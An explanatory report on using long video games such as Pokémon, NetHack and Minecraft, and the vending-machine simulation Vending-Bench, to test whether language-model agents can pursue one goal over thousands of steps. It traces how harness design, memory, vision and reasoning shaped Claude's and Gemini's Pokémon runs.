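# Long games and simulated businesses as tests of sustained goal pursuit by language-model agents

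## What does a game lasting days test that a short task does not?

Since 2023, researchers and hobbyists have set language models to play long video games and run small simulated businesses, to see whether a model can keep pursuing one goal over thousands of decisions. A language model, the kind of system behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, takes in text, often with images, and produces text. By itself, it answers one prompt and stops. To make it play a game, a programmer writes a loop that repeatedly shows it the state of the game and carries out the action it chooses. A model working in such a loop is called an agent. A run is one attempt by one agent, from the start of the game until it ends or somebody gives up.

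The best-known settings are the role-playing game Pokémon, the building and survival game Minecraft, the dungeon game NetHack, and Vending-Bench, a simulation in which the agent runs a vending machine. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took 406 hours to finish Pokémon Blue in 2025. The usual agent tests of 2024, in which a model browsed the web or fixed a software bug, took a few dozen rounds of interaction at most, according to *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a benchmark of NetHack and five other games.

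Games suit this kind of test because the simulators are cheap to run (though the model calls are not), every action leaves a record that anyone can read afterwards, and no single clever answer finishes the game. David Hershey of the AI company Anthropic built Claude Plays Pokémon, a public stream of Claude playing Pokémon Red. In Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, he explains that he wanted to see how the model handles very long tasks. He didn't program a route for Claude to follow because that would only have tested whether Claude follows instructions, which he already knew it does.

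*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulates a business in which each chore is very simple, such as ordering stock, setting prices or collecting cash. If an agent can do every chore and still ruins the business, it probably lacks long-horizon coherence, the ability to keep its actions consistent with one goal and with earlier events over a very long run.

### One turn of a Pokémon run

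*Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the loop between agent and game formally. At time t, the agent receives an image of the screen, oₜ, and a text map of the visible tiles, mₜ. It selects an action aₜ from a fixed set of buttons, the game advances, and the agent receives oₜ₊₁ and mₜ₊₁. Much of the game's internal state is hidden, so the agent has to infer it. A step is one call to the model and the actions that follow from it.

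In *claude plays pokemon*, the blogger michaelyliu6 reconstructed how the agent takes each step from the first public stream in early 2025. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the agent's own notes, a summary of earlier play and the recent history of actions and results. The model reasons in writing and then calls one of three tools, which press buttons, walk the character to a chosen spot on the screen, or edit the notes. The program executes the call and returns a new screenshot, along with facts read directly from the game's memory, such as the character's coordinates, the team's health and which tiles are walkable. It then saves everything and starts again.

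A model carries nothing over from one call to the next, so the software around it, called the harness, has to rebuild the prompt every time. Claude cannot see earlier turns unless the harness sends them again, according to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026). The harness determines what the model sees, which tools it has and how its history is preserved. Karten and colleagues divide a harness into four parts: the prompt, sub-agents (separate model calls for narrow jobs such as planning a battle), skills (reusable routines such as a path-finder) and memory. Any score therefore measures the model and the harness together.

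A model's context window is the amount of text and images it can take into account in one call. Engineers measure it in tokens, units of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Claude's window in the first stream held 200,000 tokens, and a Pokémon run produces far more than that. Models recall details less accurately as the window fills, which limits how much a larger window would help. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls this effect "context rot".

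The usual remedy is compaction. When the history in the 2025 stream passed a set number of turns, Claude wrote a summary of recent progress, and the program replaced the full history with that summary. This let the run continue, but anything the summary left out was lost, and some details turn out to matter only much later.

Notes survive compaction. In that stream, they covered current status, progress, objectives and inventory. Claude could edit them at any time, and after each compaction another model call checked them for contradictions and stale entries. Agents differ a lot in what they write down. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 mostly transcribed what characters in the game had said, and kept two near-identical files about caterpillar Pokémon. The later Opus 4.6 kept a file of lessons from its own failures.

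### The parts of sustained goal pursuit

One page of Claude's notes, which michaelyliu6 reproduces, illustrates what a long run demands. Claude had just come through the Mt. Moon cave to Cerulean City, and its Pikachu was down to 10 of 36 health points. It was standing in front of an ordinary house but noted that it was at the Pokémon Center, where players heal their teams. It planned to go in, heal, and then look for the city's gym. A few steps later, after trying to enter without success, it worked out the mistake.

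This episode involves most of what sustained goal pursuit requires. The agent has to keep its goal, so that winning the game still governs what it does at step 20,000, when most of the text in its context window is about doors and potions. If its goal changes along the way without a new instruction, that is goal drift. The agent also has to choose subgoals, such as healing before exploring, and track the state of the world, including where it is and what it has already done. In Cerulean City, it recorded something false about that state. Finally, it has to notice failure, which was easy at the door, and recover by trying something else. An agent that keeps trying the same door is in a loop, a stretch of repeated actions that do not advance the goal.

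A short task barely tests whether an agent can keep hold of its goal and remember what has happened, because the instruction and everything since fit in the context window. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, gradually lengthened tasks in four domains, including web browsing and databases, and classified the failures in more than 3,100 runs. As tasks grew longer, success fell, and planning errors and forgotten constraints made up a larger share of the failures.

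Failures are also harder to notice when the environment doesn't report them. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival sandbox, most agents eventually got past errors that the game reported, often after a lot of trial and error. They were much worse at remembering the last small steps of a long job when no error message prompted them.

A game score does not isolate any of this. The Cerulean City mistake probably began with perception, since Claude misread a picture of a house. Hershey gave Claude access to the game's memory because the model's vision was so poor. Such help can change results considerably. In *lmgame-Bench* (2025), models did better at the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban when they received the board as symbols, and better at the number puzzle 2048 when they had a memory aid. *GameWorld* (2026) sorts the failures of game-playing agents into instruction-following, perception, fine control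 and long-horizon memory, and only the last of these is mainly about keeping to a plan over time.

A model's prior knowledge of a game also makes its score harder to interpret. Claude knew the names of Pokémon's gym leaders, and the order in which to fight them, before it started playing. But models don't always act on such knowledge. Paglieri and colleagues found that models playing NetHack often died from eating rotten food, even though the same models correctly identified it as dangerous when asked.

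One proposal for separating ability from pursuit comes from Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's available resources and capabilities towards a given goal, and measure it as

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (full-use score − random score)

The random score is what an agent gets by choosing actions at random. The full-use score is what that agent would get if it used all its ability, which the researchers estimate by testing each sub-skill alone. A value of 1 means the agent used its abilities fully, even if it failed at the task. In one test, models had to measure blocks with a noisy instrument and then build the tallest possible tower from two of them. Models that measured carefully when asked only about height often took too few measurements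 when they also had to build the tower.

A whole game of Pokémon does not divide so neatly into skills that can be tested separately, so we should not expect a clean number of this kind for it. But the distinction still matters for interpreting the results, because consistent failure may come from limited ability rather than a missing goal, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cautions. An agent that wanders around a cave for three days may be trying to get out but lack the ability to do it.

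### How errors compound

Length also matters because small error rates compound. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and any single error ruins the run, then the chance of getting through t steps is pᵗ. At 99.9% reliability per step, an agent gets through 1,000 steps about 37% of the time and 10,000 steps about 0.0045% of the time, or one run in 22,000.

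Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around. The number of steps H that an agent can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has even odds of completing a task of about 69 steps. With 99.9% reliability per step, the length rises to about 693 steps, and with 99.99% to about 6,930. On a ten-step task these three agents look almost alike, with success rates of roughly 90%, 99% and 99.9%. Over thousands of steps their success rates differ widely, which is probably the simplest argument for long tests.

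Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions behind the formula are crude. To check whether reliability stays constant, they gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. When it answered without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its chance of getting every answer right fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns declined as the run went on, and it declined further when the researchers planted errors in the model's history. Past mistakes did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering.

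It is still unclear whether the risk of failure rises or falls during more realistic tasks. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent faces a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. Under that model, every agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on.

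*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this conclusion does not follow from the curves used to support it. Tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, and an agent's successes on long tasks come disproportionately from the easy ones, so the risk of failure can appear to fall even if it is constant within every task. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. In one set of these runs, Zhao finds evidence against a constant or falling risk for five leading models, but the evidence rests on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. In a newer set, the result depends on how the human completion times were obtained.

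The assumption that every error is fatal fits most games badly. A player who loses a battle in Pokémon goes back to a Pokémon Center and carries on. Outside games, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* that agents completed the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake. So pᵗ is only a starting point, because how easily an agent can recover from errors in an environment matters as well as the environment's length.

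### Four environments compared

| | Pokémon | Minecraft | NetHack | Vending-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Beat the gym leaders, then the Elite Four and the champion | Set by the tester: often a diamond, or killing the Ender Dragon | Fetch the Amulet of Yendor from the dungeon and ascend | Make money from a vending machine, starting with $500 |
| Typical length | Thousands to tens of thousands of model actions | No standard figure: one call may press a key or start a whole program | 10,000 to 100,000 game turns for a full game | Up to 2,000 messages, about 25 million tokens |
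| Does the world change between runs? | Map fixed, battles partly random | Yes, unless the tester fixes the world | Yes, new dungeons each time | Same start, but sales and suppliers' replies vary |
| Is death final? | No | Usually not, though the player drops carried items | Yes | Bankruptcy is: ten days in a row without paying the $2 fee end the run |
| Score | Milestones such as badges, sometimes also time or actions | Items obtained or milestones reached | Progression, from 0 to 100 | Net worth at the end |

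The row on changing worlds matters because a model may have memorised a world that stays the same. Models train on a great deal of writing about Pokémon, and the game's map never changes, so a model may already know part of the route. Karten and colleagues respond that using this knowledge to make thousands of sound decisions is a different skill from recalling it. NetHack generates a new dungeon for each run, so a model can't learn the route in advance, but it can still know the rules and the standard advice.

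Paglieri and colleagues derived NetHack's progression score from records of human games. The score reflects how likely a human player was to win after reaching a given dungeon level or experience level, and the agent gets the higher of the two values. Few people win NetHack, so an agent can descend several levels and still score close to zero.

The lengths in the table are in different units. A Pokémon action in *The PokeAgent Challenge* is one output from the agent, which may contain several button presses. NetHack's figure counts game turns, and Vending-Bench's counts messages. The number of steps an agent takes also doesn't measure how long the task is. Wang and colleagues define a task's intrinsic horizon as the fewest effective actions with which the best possible player could complete it. By this definition, an agent that spends 50 actions failing at something simple is still doing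 a short task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed about 35,000 actions to win three of the eight badges in Pokémon Red, while OpenAI's GPT-5 later finished the whole game in 6,470 steps. The harnesses and the counting differed, but a large part of Claude's 35,000 actions must have been unnecessary.

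## How did Claude come to finish Pokémon Red, and what held it up?

Claude finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, fifteen months after Anthropic began streaming the attempt publicly. Seven earlier models had tried and failed on the same stream, spending most of their steps in a few places.

The game is fairly linear. The player walks through towns, caves and buildings and has to beat eight gym leaders, each of whom awards a badge. Some paths stay closed until the player finds a key or learns a special move, such as Cut, which removes certain trees, or Strength, which lets the player push boulders. Claude was reasonably good at battles from early on, but it nearly always had trouble because it couldn't find its way.

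Most of the detailed record comes from viewers, who could read Claude's written reasoning on screen. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (Bradshaw, 2025) described the first public runs. Bradshaw then edited two longer accounts, *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* (2025) and *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026), by a friend who had watched much of the stream. These observations are careful, but they cover only one run at a time.

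| Model | Start | How far it got | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated version) | Autumn 2024, inside Anthropic | Viridian Forest, before the first badge | No figure |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Three badges in Anthropic's own test, two in the best early public run | About 35,000 in each |
| Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 | From May 2025 | No further than 3.7 Sonnet | No figure |
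| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | All eight badges, then Victory Road | About 230,000 |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Victory Road | About 30,000 to get there, then months inside |
| Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | Finished the game in May | No total |

### The harness and its changes

In the first public harness, the walking tool accepted only destinations on the current screen. It calculated the shortest path from the game's own data about walkable tiles and returned an error if no path existed. Claude therefore didn't have to steer around corners, but it had to work out what lay beyond the edge of the screen. It also saw nothing between screenshots, so, as Engadget explains, it could not watch its character move or notice the moment it bumped into a tree.

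According to a viewer's comment on Bradshaw's post, Hershey said he had tried not to "hyper engineer" the harness because he wanted to learn what Claude could do with a straightforward set of tools. Claude also had standing instructions not to trust its own knowledge of the game, according to michaelyliu6.

The early versions included some coaching. A second copy of Claude, known to viewers as Critic Claude, regularly reviewed the main model's actions and tried to keep it from getting stuck. The prompt contained general advice and hints about the graphics. The harness also restricted button presses and memory files, so Claude had fewer ways to go wrong. In a reply to readers of *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, its publishers list these among the supports Hershey had since removed or relaxed.

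Joshua Levine, another observer, quotes Hershey's list of further changes to the harness for Opus 4.5. The walking tool now worked on water, which matters once the player has the move Surf, and it no longer led Claude across floor tiles that spin or teleport the player. If Claude did step on a spinning tile, the harness waited for the character to stop before taking the next screenshot. The two changes for spinning tiles made one maze, the Team Rocket Hideout, easier than it had been for earlier models.

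For Opus 4.7, Hershey added tools for zooming in on part of the screen and for storing full or partial screenshots for reference. Claude could also queue longer sequences of button presses in one step, including repeated presses of A in menus and conversations.

So the harness's help both increased and decreased over the fifteen months, and a later model's better result isn't necessarily due to more help. We also can't separate the harness's effect from the model's, because the older models haven't done full runs in the newer versions. A full run takes too long and costs too much.

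### From the first room to the third badge

Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.0 Sonnet never left the house where the game begins. The failure is less serious than it sounds, because children got stuck there too. Sam Marks, commenting on Bradshaw's post, recalled getting stuck in the first room at eight or nine because the player has to stand on a carpet and press down to leave. Enough children had the same problem that the makers redrew the carpet in the game's remake.

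Hershey took up the project around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. An updated version of that model came out in the autumn and reached Viridian Forest, according to the headset maker VIVE's reading of Anthropic's chart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length before acting, won three badges in Anthropic's test. Anthropic attributed this to the model's readiness to try several strategies and question its earlier assumptions.

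On the public stream, 3.7 Sonnet showed less of this readiness. Its second attempt took 78 hours to get through Mt. Moon, a cave with a few levels and a few opponents. By Bradshaw's estimate of about 40 hours per 10,000 actions, the cave took up more than half of that 35,000-action run. After leaving the cave, Claude won its second badge, then stalled because it never worked out that it had to talk to a character called Bill. It kept returning to the same buildings and sometimes complained that the game might be broken.

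In the third attempt, Claude got stuck outside the Mt. Moon cave as much as inside it. Claude knew that Route 4 leads to Cerulean City, the next town. The game uses the name Route 4 for the paths on both sides of Mt. Moon, so Claude concluded that it could walk around the mountain. When it strayed into the cave, it deliberately let its whole team faint, because the game then returns the player to the last Pokémon Center, which was outside. After one of these returns, Claude deleted its notes on the cave because it wrongly believed it had already crossed Mt. Moon. It got out after about 69 hours, once the critic model had correctly identified the loop.

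Viewers disagreed about what held Claude back. Bradshaw blamed poor memory and weak executive function, the ability to set priorities and hold several goals at once. For instance, Claude could train its team or move towards the next town, but it did not manage to do both together. Marks suspected that Claude's executive function was not that bad, perhaps as good as a human's, and that the main problem was its memory, especially for what it had seen.

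The next four models, Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, were all released between May and September 2025. They reached the old sticking points faster but got no further in the story. Yet Opus 4 planned far better than 3.7 Sonnet. When it learned that it needed ten species of Pokémon to obtain Flash, a move that lights up a dark cave, it spent about a day catching them without getting distracted, then got the move and went straight to the cave. But Hershey judged that it read the Game Boy screen about as poorly as 3.7 Sonnet. If planning had been the main obstacle, Opus 4 should have got further. For this stretch of the game, then, Marks was probably closer to the truth, with sight as the main weakness.

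### A tree, an arrow and a key

Opus 4.5, which started playing in late November 2025, had much better vision than earlier models. It recognised gyms, shops and Pokémon Centers on screen and found doors without trouble. It also used its notes far better. It got through Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps.

Claude still got stuck outside the gym of Erika, the fourth leader, where the player has to cut down a tree to reach the entrance. Claude knew that the move Cut was involved, but it spent about 8,000 steps over four days circling the top of the building and trying to walk through walls and cut through the roof. The tree was on screen for part of this time. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* describes how Claude walked past the tree while looking for an open path, gave up, and noticed it a few minutes later on the way back.

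Claude eventually put off the gym and went to the Team Rocket Hideout, a maze of floor arrows that send the player spinning across the room. It needed to reach an elevator to its right, but the only route was over two arrows to its left. Claude visited this spot dozens of times but noticed the arrows on fewer than five visits, which delayed it by about 9,000 steps. It also mistook a stretch of grey wall for the elevator. When it returned to Erika's gym, more than 13,000 steps after leaving, it found the right tree almost immediately.

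Claude could identify trees and arrows when it wasn't expecting something else, but its perception got worse as it came closer to what it thought was the goal, so better vision alone would not have fixed the problem. The account compares these failures to inattentional blindness in humans, such as when people counting basketball passes in an experiment fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit. The comparison seems fair as a description, though nobody has examined what happens inside the model when it makes these mistakes.

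Silph Co., an office building with many floors and locked doors, took far longer. The Card Key that opens the doors lies on the floor in an out-of-the-way part of the building. Opus 4.5 reached the building after about 29,000 steps and spent just over 50,000 more inside. According to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, Opus 4.5 was the only Claude model to become convinced that items on the ground were worthless. It checked and rechecked the floors for weeks. It rarely noticed the key, and when it did, it often dismissed it as an irrelevant character. It finally picked the key up on one trip, for no reason that viewers could identify.

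Claude's vision and memory were both weak. It mistook a ball on the floor for a person, even though the harness labelled the spot as a character or item, and it could not keep track of which parts of the building it had searched. But its worst mistake was probably strategic. Picking up an item takes a step or two, and a player who always picks up everything will get the key without recognising it. Claude had ruled out the correct answer and did not reconsider after tens of thousands of steps without success.

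Opus 4.5 did surprisingly well in the next stage, the Safari Zone, where the player has to cross a park within a fixed number of steps. Hershey had told The Information in February 2025, for its piece *Anthropic's Secret Trick for Measuring Claude*, that he expected Claude to struggle there. Opus 4.5 finished it in about 8,000 steps by searching methodically and writing down where it had been. It left behind the Gold Teeth, an item that the player trades for Strength, but when it needed Strength much later, it used its notes to get back there quickly.

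### The Cinnabar Mansion

In the mansion on Cinnabar Island, the player looks for a Secret Key among barriers controlled by switches. Pressing a switch can open one path and close another, so the player has to remember the current setting and how each setting affects the barriers. Opus 4.5 spent about 112,000 steps there. It could not connect its presses with the state of the barriers, and it kept making mistakes and recording them in its notes as facts. When it finally found the key, viewers credited luck more than understanding.

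The same model did well in the Safari Zone and very poorly in the mansion. Its habit of writing things down helped it in the Safari Zone, where a note that an area is empty stays true, but probably hurt it in the mansion, where a note that a passage is blocked becomes false as soon as Claude presses the next switch, unless the note also records the switch setting at the time. Claude has no other memory to check its notes against, so a false note outlasts the mistake that produced it.

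Poor vision seems to have mattered less here, though we can't rule it out, because a model that misreads a barrier will also misjudge what the switch did. The main failure was in working out cause and effect across rooms and remembering the result. Opus 4.5 took roughly 230,000 steps before its run ended, about 70% of them in Silph Co. and the mansion.

### Did Claude see the switches in Victory Road?

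Victory Road is the last cave before the final battles. Its barriers open when the player pushes a boulder onto a floor switch, which looks like a tile with a round mark. Opus 4.5 got there in early 2026 and was still trying to get through when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about two weeks later. Hershey then restarted the game with the new model.

Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, compared with around 200,000 for Opus 4.5, but then stayed there for months. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder to every tile it could reach. This method was impractical for the later puzzles, which had many more positions to try, and Claude began to doubt that there was a switch at all.

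*A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* says that neither model could see the switches. A viewer who commented on the account disagrees, saying that Opus 4.6, and as far as the viewer recalled Opus 4.5 too, recognised that the switch tile looked different from its neighbours and considered various explanations. According to the viewer, Opus 4.6 often took the tile for an item and lost interest, and at other times dismissed it as floor decoration. Sometimes it even suggested that the tile might be a switch and pushed the boulder there on purpose. It occasionally thought of finding the right tile before moving any boulders, but then got distracted by a ladder or went back to testing random positions.

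The comment contains strong evidence against a pure failure of sight. At some point Claude had written a note describing what a switch looked like, and the note helped it with later puzzles until Claude deleted it while tidying its files. A written description can't help a model that receives no usable picture of the tile. The viewer concluded that the trouble was mostly reasoning and strategy, with some weakness in visual memory, since a child at this stage of the game knows what an item looks like and can rule out that possibility.

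Still, the two explanations overlap. "Seeing" a switch could mean noticing that a tile is unusual or recognising what it is for, and Opus 4.6 seems to have done the first much more reliably than the second. When a tile looks blurry, "decoration" is a more plausible guess. Opus 4.7 recognised the switches, which suggests that sharper vision helped, though that model also differed from Opus 4.6 in other ways.

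### The run that finished the game

Hershey had presumably added the zoom tool because of the Victory Road switches, but Opus 4.7 could make them out without zooming in. One viewer thought that the model made little use of the tool in the critical parts of the run. The tool did help elsewhere, such as in seeing which way the arrows pointed in the Team Rocket Hideout.

Claude's spatial reasoning remained slow even when the switches were visible. In one puzzle, its notes and a stored screenshot both showed a switch to the left, but it took Claude nearly a day to realise that it should keep pushing the boulder left. Its vision was also unreliable. In Silph Co., it mistook a door for a conveyor belt, could not work out where to use the Card Key, and left. It solved the problem when it came back later.

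The stored screenshots helped Opus 4.7 correct a mistake that every Claude model makes at first. The models look for a red roof on the Pokémon Center in Cerulean City, as in later versions of the game, but the roof is blue. Opus 4.7 walked past the right building, which had "Poké" written on it, and mistook it for the shop. When it later found a building marked "Mart", it checked its screenshot and worked out that the earlier building had probably been the Pokémon Center. According to the account, the screenshot tool was probably not decisive in the run.

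It also helped that none of Claude's Pokémon could learn Dig, an escape move that earlier models had used to abandon caves halfway through. One viewer thought the option to press A several times in one step may have mattered more than the new visual tools, because it let Claude escape wild Pokémon in fewer steps and so fill less of its context window with irrelevant battles. But Claude wasted time switching between unfinished dungeons.

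The final battles took a couple of attempts. After a close defeat by Blue, the champion, Claude bought healing items and revives and remembered to use one of them in the deciding fight. Earlier models had rarely prepared for anything more than a few minutes ahead.

A reader asked whether Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on Pokémon after all the publicity. The account's publishers saw no reason to think so, arguing that Anthropic would probably have done it sooner and that the improvement looked like previous ones. Their argument is plausible, but it is an inference made from outside Anthropic.

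### Why the step counts don't compare

Step counts from different runs are a poor basis for comparing rates of progress, partly because the number of button presses that fit into one step has changed. If advancing a conversation takes ten presses of A, one harness might record ten steps and another a single step. A viewer of the winning run suspected that Opus 4.7 would look slower than Opus 4.6 if we counted button presses. But allowing Opus 4.6 as many presses per step would not necessarily have made it faster, since it might have made more mistakes with the longer sequences.

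Players can complete many of the game's milestones in different orders, and Opus 4.7 often entered a dungeon, left to do something else and returned. A chart of steady movement from one milestone to the next does not show these detours.

Then there is chance, which is easy to underestimate with only one long run per model. Suppose that Opus 4.5 had a small, constant probability of picking up the Card Key at each step, and that the average wait was 50,000 steps. The wait would then follow a geometric distribution, for which

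P(wait longer than t steps) ≈ e^(−t/50,000)

A second run of the same model in the same harness would have about an 18% chance of finding the key within 10,000 steps and about a 14% chance of needing more than 100,000. Claude's search was surely not this random, but the calculation shows that one observed wait is weak evidence about a model. The difference between 30,000 and 200,000 steps to Victory Road is large enough that Opus 4.6 was very probably better than Opus 4.5, but smaller differences may be due to chance.

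### An accumulation of small gains

*On getting unstuck* (2026), by another observer, finds that Claude's memory, spatial reasoning and resistance to tunnel vision all improved steadily, with no sudden change from hopeless to competent, until it was just good enough to get past the last obstacles. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* agrees that Opus 4.7 was no big leap in intelligence, and does not consider it better than Opus 4.6 in every respect.

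Claude's win could look sudden even though its abilities improved gradually, because the game's obstacles come largely one after another and each demands a somewhat different mix of abilities. A model stops at the first obstacle that requires an ability it lacks, however good it is at the rest. This is why four models in 2025 could become faster without getting further, and why Opus 4.6 could shorten the journey to Victory Road so sharply and still not finish. By then Claude had most of the abilities it needed, and a moderate improvement in vision was enough for it to finish the game. Vision kept improving after that, and Claude Fable 5 later finished FireRed, the remake of the same game, from screenshots alone, according to Anthropic. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished Pokémon Blue a year before Claude's win, with more help from its harness.

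## How much of a Pokémon result is the model's own work?

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue on 2 May 2025, when no Claude model had got past the third badge in Pokémon Red, which is almost the same game. Much of that gap probably came from the harness. The Gemini and Claude models had also learned a great deal about Pokémon from their training data. The harness's effect is easier to study because developers can change the harness but can't delete a model's knowledge of a game.

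### What Gemini's harness supplied

Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, built the harness and streamed the run. He describes it in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025). Each turn, the harness took a screenshot, drew a grid over it and sent it to Gemini with data from the game's memory, such as the player's position and the state of the team. It also kept a text map of each area, which filled in as Gemini explored. A summary replaced older messages about every 100 actions.

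Separate calls to the same model handled three narrower jobs. A pathfinder planned routes through mazes, a "boulder puzzle strategist" worked out how to push the boulders in Victory Road, and a critic reviewed recent play every 25 turns and suggested what to do next. The critic's suggestions came from Gemini's own knowledge of the game and could be wrong.

Neither puzzle helper ran path-finding code. For the pathfinder, Gemini was prompted to simulate a path-finding algorithm by reasoning alone and to check the route against the map, according to the appendix of Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reproduces. The pathfinder produced routes of up to 150 actions, according to the technical report. So Gemini had more help than Claude overall but did more of its own route-finding, since Claude's walking tool calculated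 paths in code.

The map was probably a bigger help. It fills in automatically, so it keeps a record of where the agent has searched. Claude Opus 4.5 later failed to keep track of this in Silph Co. Zhang defends the map by arguing that humans build mental maps as they play and current models can't. That is a good reason to include it if the aim is to see how far Gemini can get, but a run with the map doesn't show whether Gemini could have kept track of its exploration without it.

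Gemini hardly needed to see the game either. It read the Game Boy screen poorly, so the harness translated the important information into text. When Zhang removed the images entirely for part of the first run, Gemini played about as well. Several of Claude's worst obstacles, by contrast, were at least partly visual.

The first run took 813 hours, and Zhang changed the harness as problems came up. He says his only specific hint was to talk to a certain opponent twice to get a key, which was necessary because of a bug in the game. The second run used a fixed harness and took 406.5 hours. The number of actions fell by a larger proportion, from about 106,500 to 36,801.

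The finished harness may not account for the whole improvement, because the second run also used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and there was only one run of each kind. Zhang had also instructed the model to act as a player completely new to the game, which Google's report describes as a plausible reason for fewer hallucinations.

This was known at the time. Bradshaw's *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* warned during the first run that the comparison was not a rigorous benchmark. *Research Notes*, by another hobbyist who tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Pokémon Red, also emphasised how heavily the results depend on the harness.

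### Changing the model and keeping the harness

Zhang later ran one of the few comparisons in which two models played a long game in the same harness, described in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. Gemini 3 Pro finished the game and beat an optional final opponent in 17 days, without losing a battle. Gemini 2.5 Pro had won four of the sixteen badges by then, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*. This was only one race, but a gap that large in the same harness must be mostly due to the model.

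Gemini 3 Pro also got more done without the developer's help. The harness did not allow the long button sequences needed for renaming a Pokémon, but it let the agent define new tools, so Gemini 3 Pro wrote one that sent the whole sequence. In the eighth gym, the data from the game's memory did not show which boulders had already fallen into place, and the agent went in a loop until it checked the screenshot.

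*Continual Harness*, a later project by Karten, Zhang and colleagues, takes the idea further with a harness that improves itself during a run without human intervention. When an agent writes its own tools and revises its own instructions, part of the harness is also the model's work, so it is less clear how to divide credit for a result between the two.

OpenAI's models have the lowest reported step counts. o3 finished Pokémon Red in 18,184 steps and GPT-5 in 6,470, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. GPT-5's count can't be compared directly with Gemini's 36,801 actions because the projects count differently. Completion times are no safer to compare. GPT-5.1 finished Pokémon Crystal in 108 hours and Gemini 3 Pro in about 424, but they used different harnesses.

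For *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten and colleagues built a single harness and ran five models in it up to the first gym of Pokémon Emerald. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest model, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. An average human took 1 hour 22 minutes. The game kept running while the models reasoned, so these times measure how fast a model responds as well as how well it plays.

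The researchers also ran the same kinds of models in general-purpose coding harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex CLI. These agents often misjudged how far they had got in the game and, over thousands of decisions, lost track of what they were doing. With no harness at all, models made almost no progress.

The winning entry in the associated competition is an extreme case, because small neural networks played the game instead of the language model. The language model divided the route into subgoals and wrote scripts for them, and the team then trained the networks to imitate and improve on the scripts. The networks reached the goal in 40 minutes, less than half the time of the best entry in which a language model played throughout.

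### Finishing the game from screenshots alone

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that the model had finished Pokémon FireRed with a "minimal, vision-only harness". Fable 5 saw only screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra information from the game. Anthropic did not publish the harness, the number of steps, the cost or the number of attempts. OpenAI mentions in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol has also finished FireRed with a vision-only harness.

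Developers use "vision-only" loosely. Qingze Hu (2026), in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased on the Fable 5 launch page*, examined nine open-source Pokémon harnesses and found only one that showed the model nothing but screenshots. Some others that claimed to use only screenshots also sent the model coordinates from the game's memory.

Hu then built a harness from Anthropic's description and tested the first part of the claim. Each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and it could press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, a summary replaced the history. Hu told the model not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon and to treat its notes as guesses. Hu had added the second rule after a false note ruined another model's run. The game was a Chinese fan translation, which probably made the text harder to read.

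Fable 5 won the first badge in 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. It reached the 2,000-turn limit on Route 3, on the way to Mt. Moon. Hu published the code, the full log and every image the model received, so the result is much easier to check than Anthropic's.

The replication was only a single run, which covered one of eight badges and stopped before Mt. Moon, Silph Co. and Victory Road, where earlier Claude models spent most of their time. Hu estimates that a complete game would take tens of thousands of turns and a few thousand dollars, based on the ratio of a human playing time of 25 hours to the 19 minutes that passed on the game's clock during the run. But that ratio gives about 158,000 turns and $5,800, and any estimate made this way is unreliable because the hard parts of the game would not go at the same pace.

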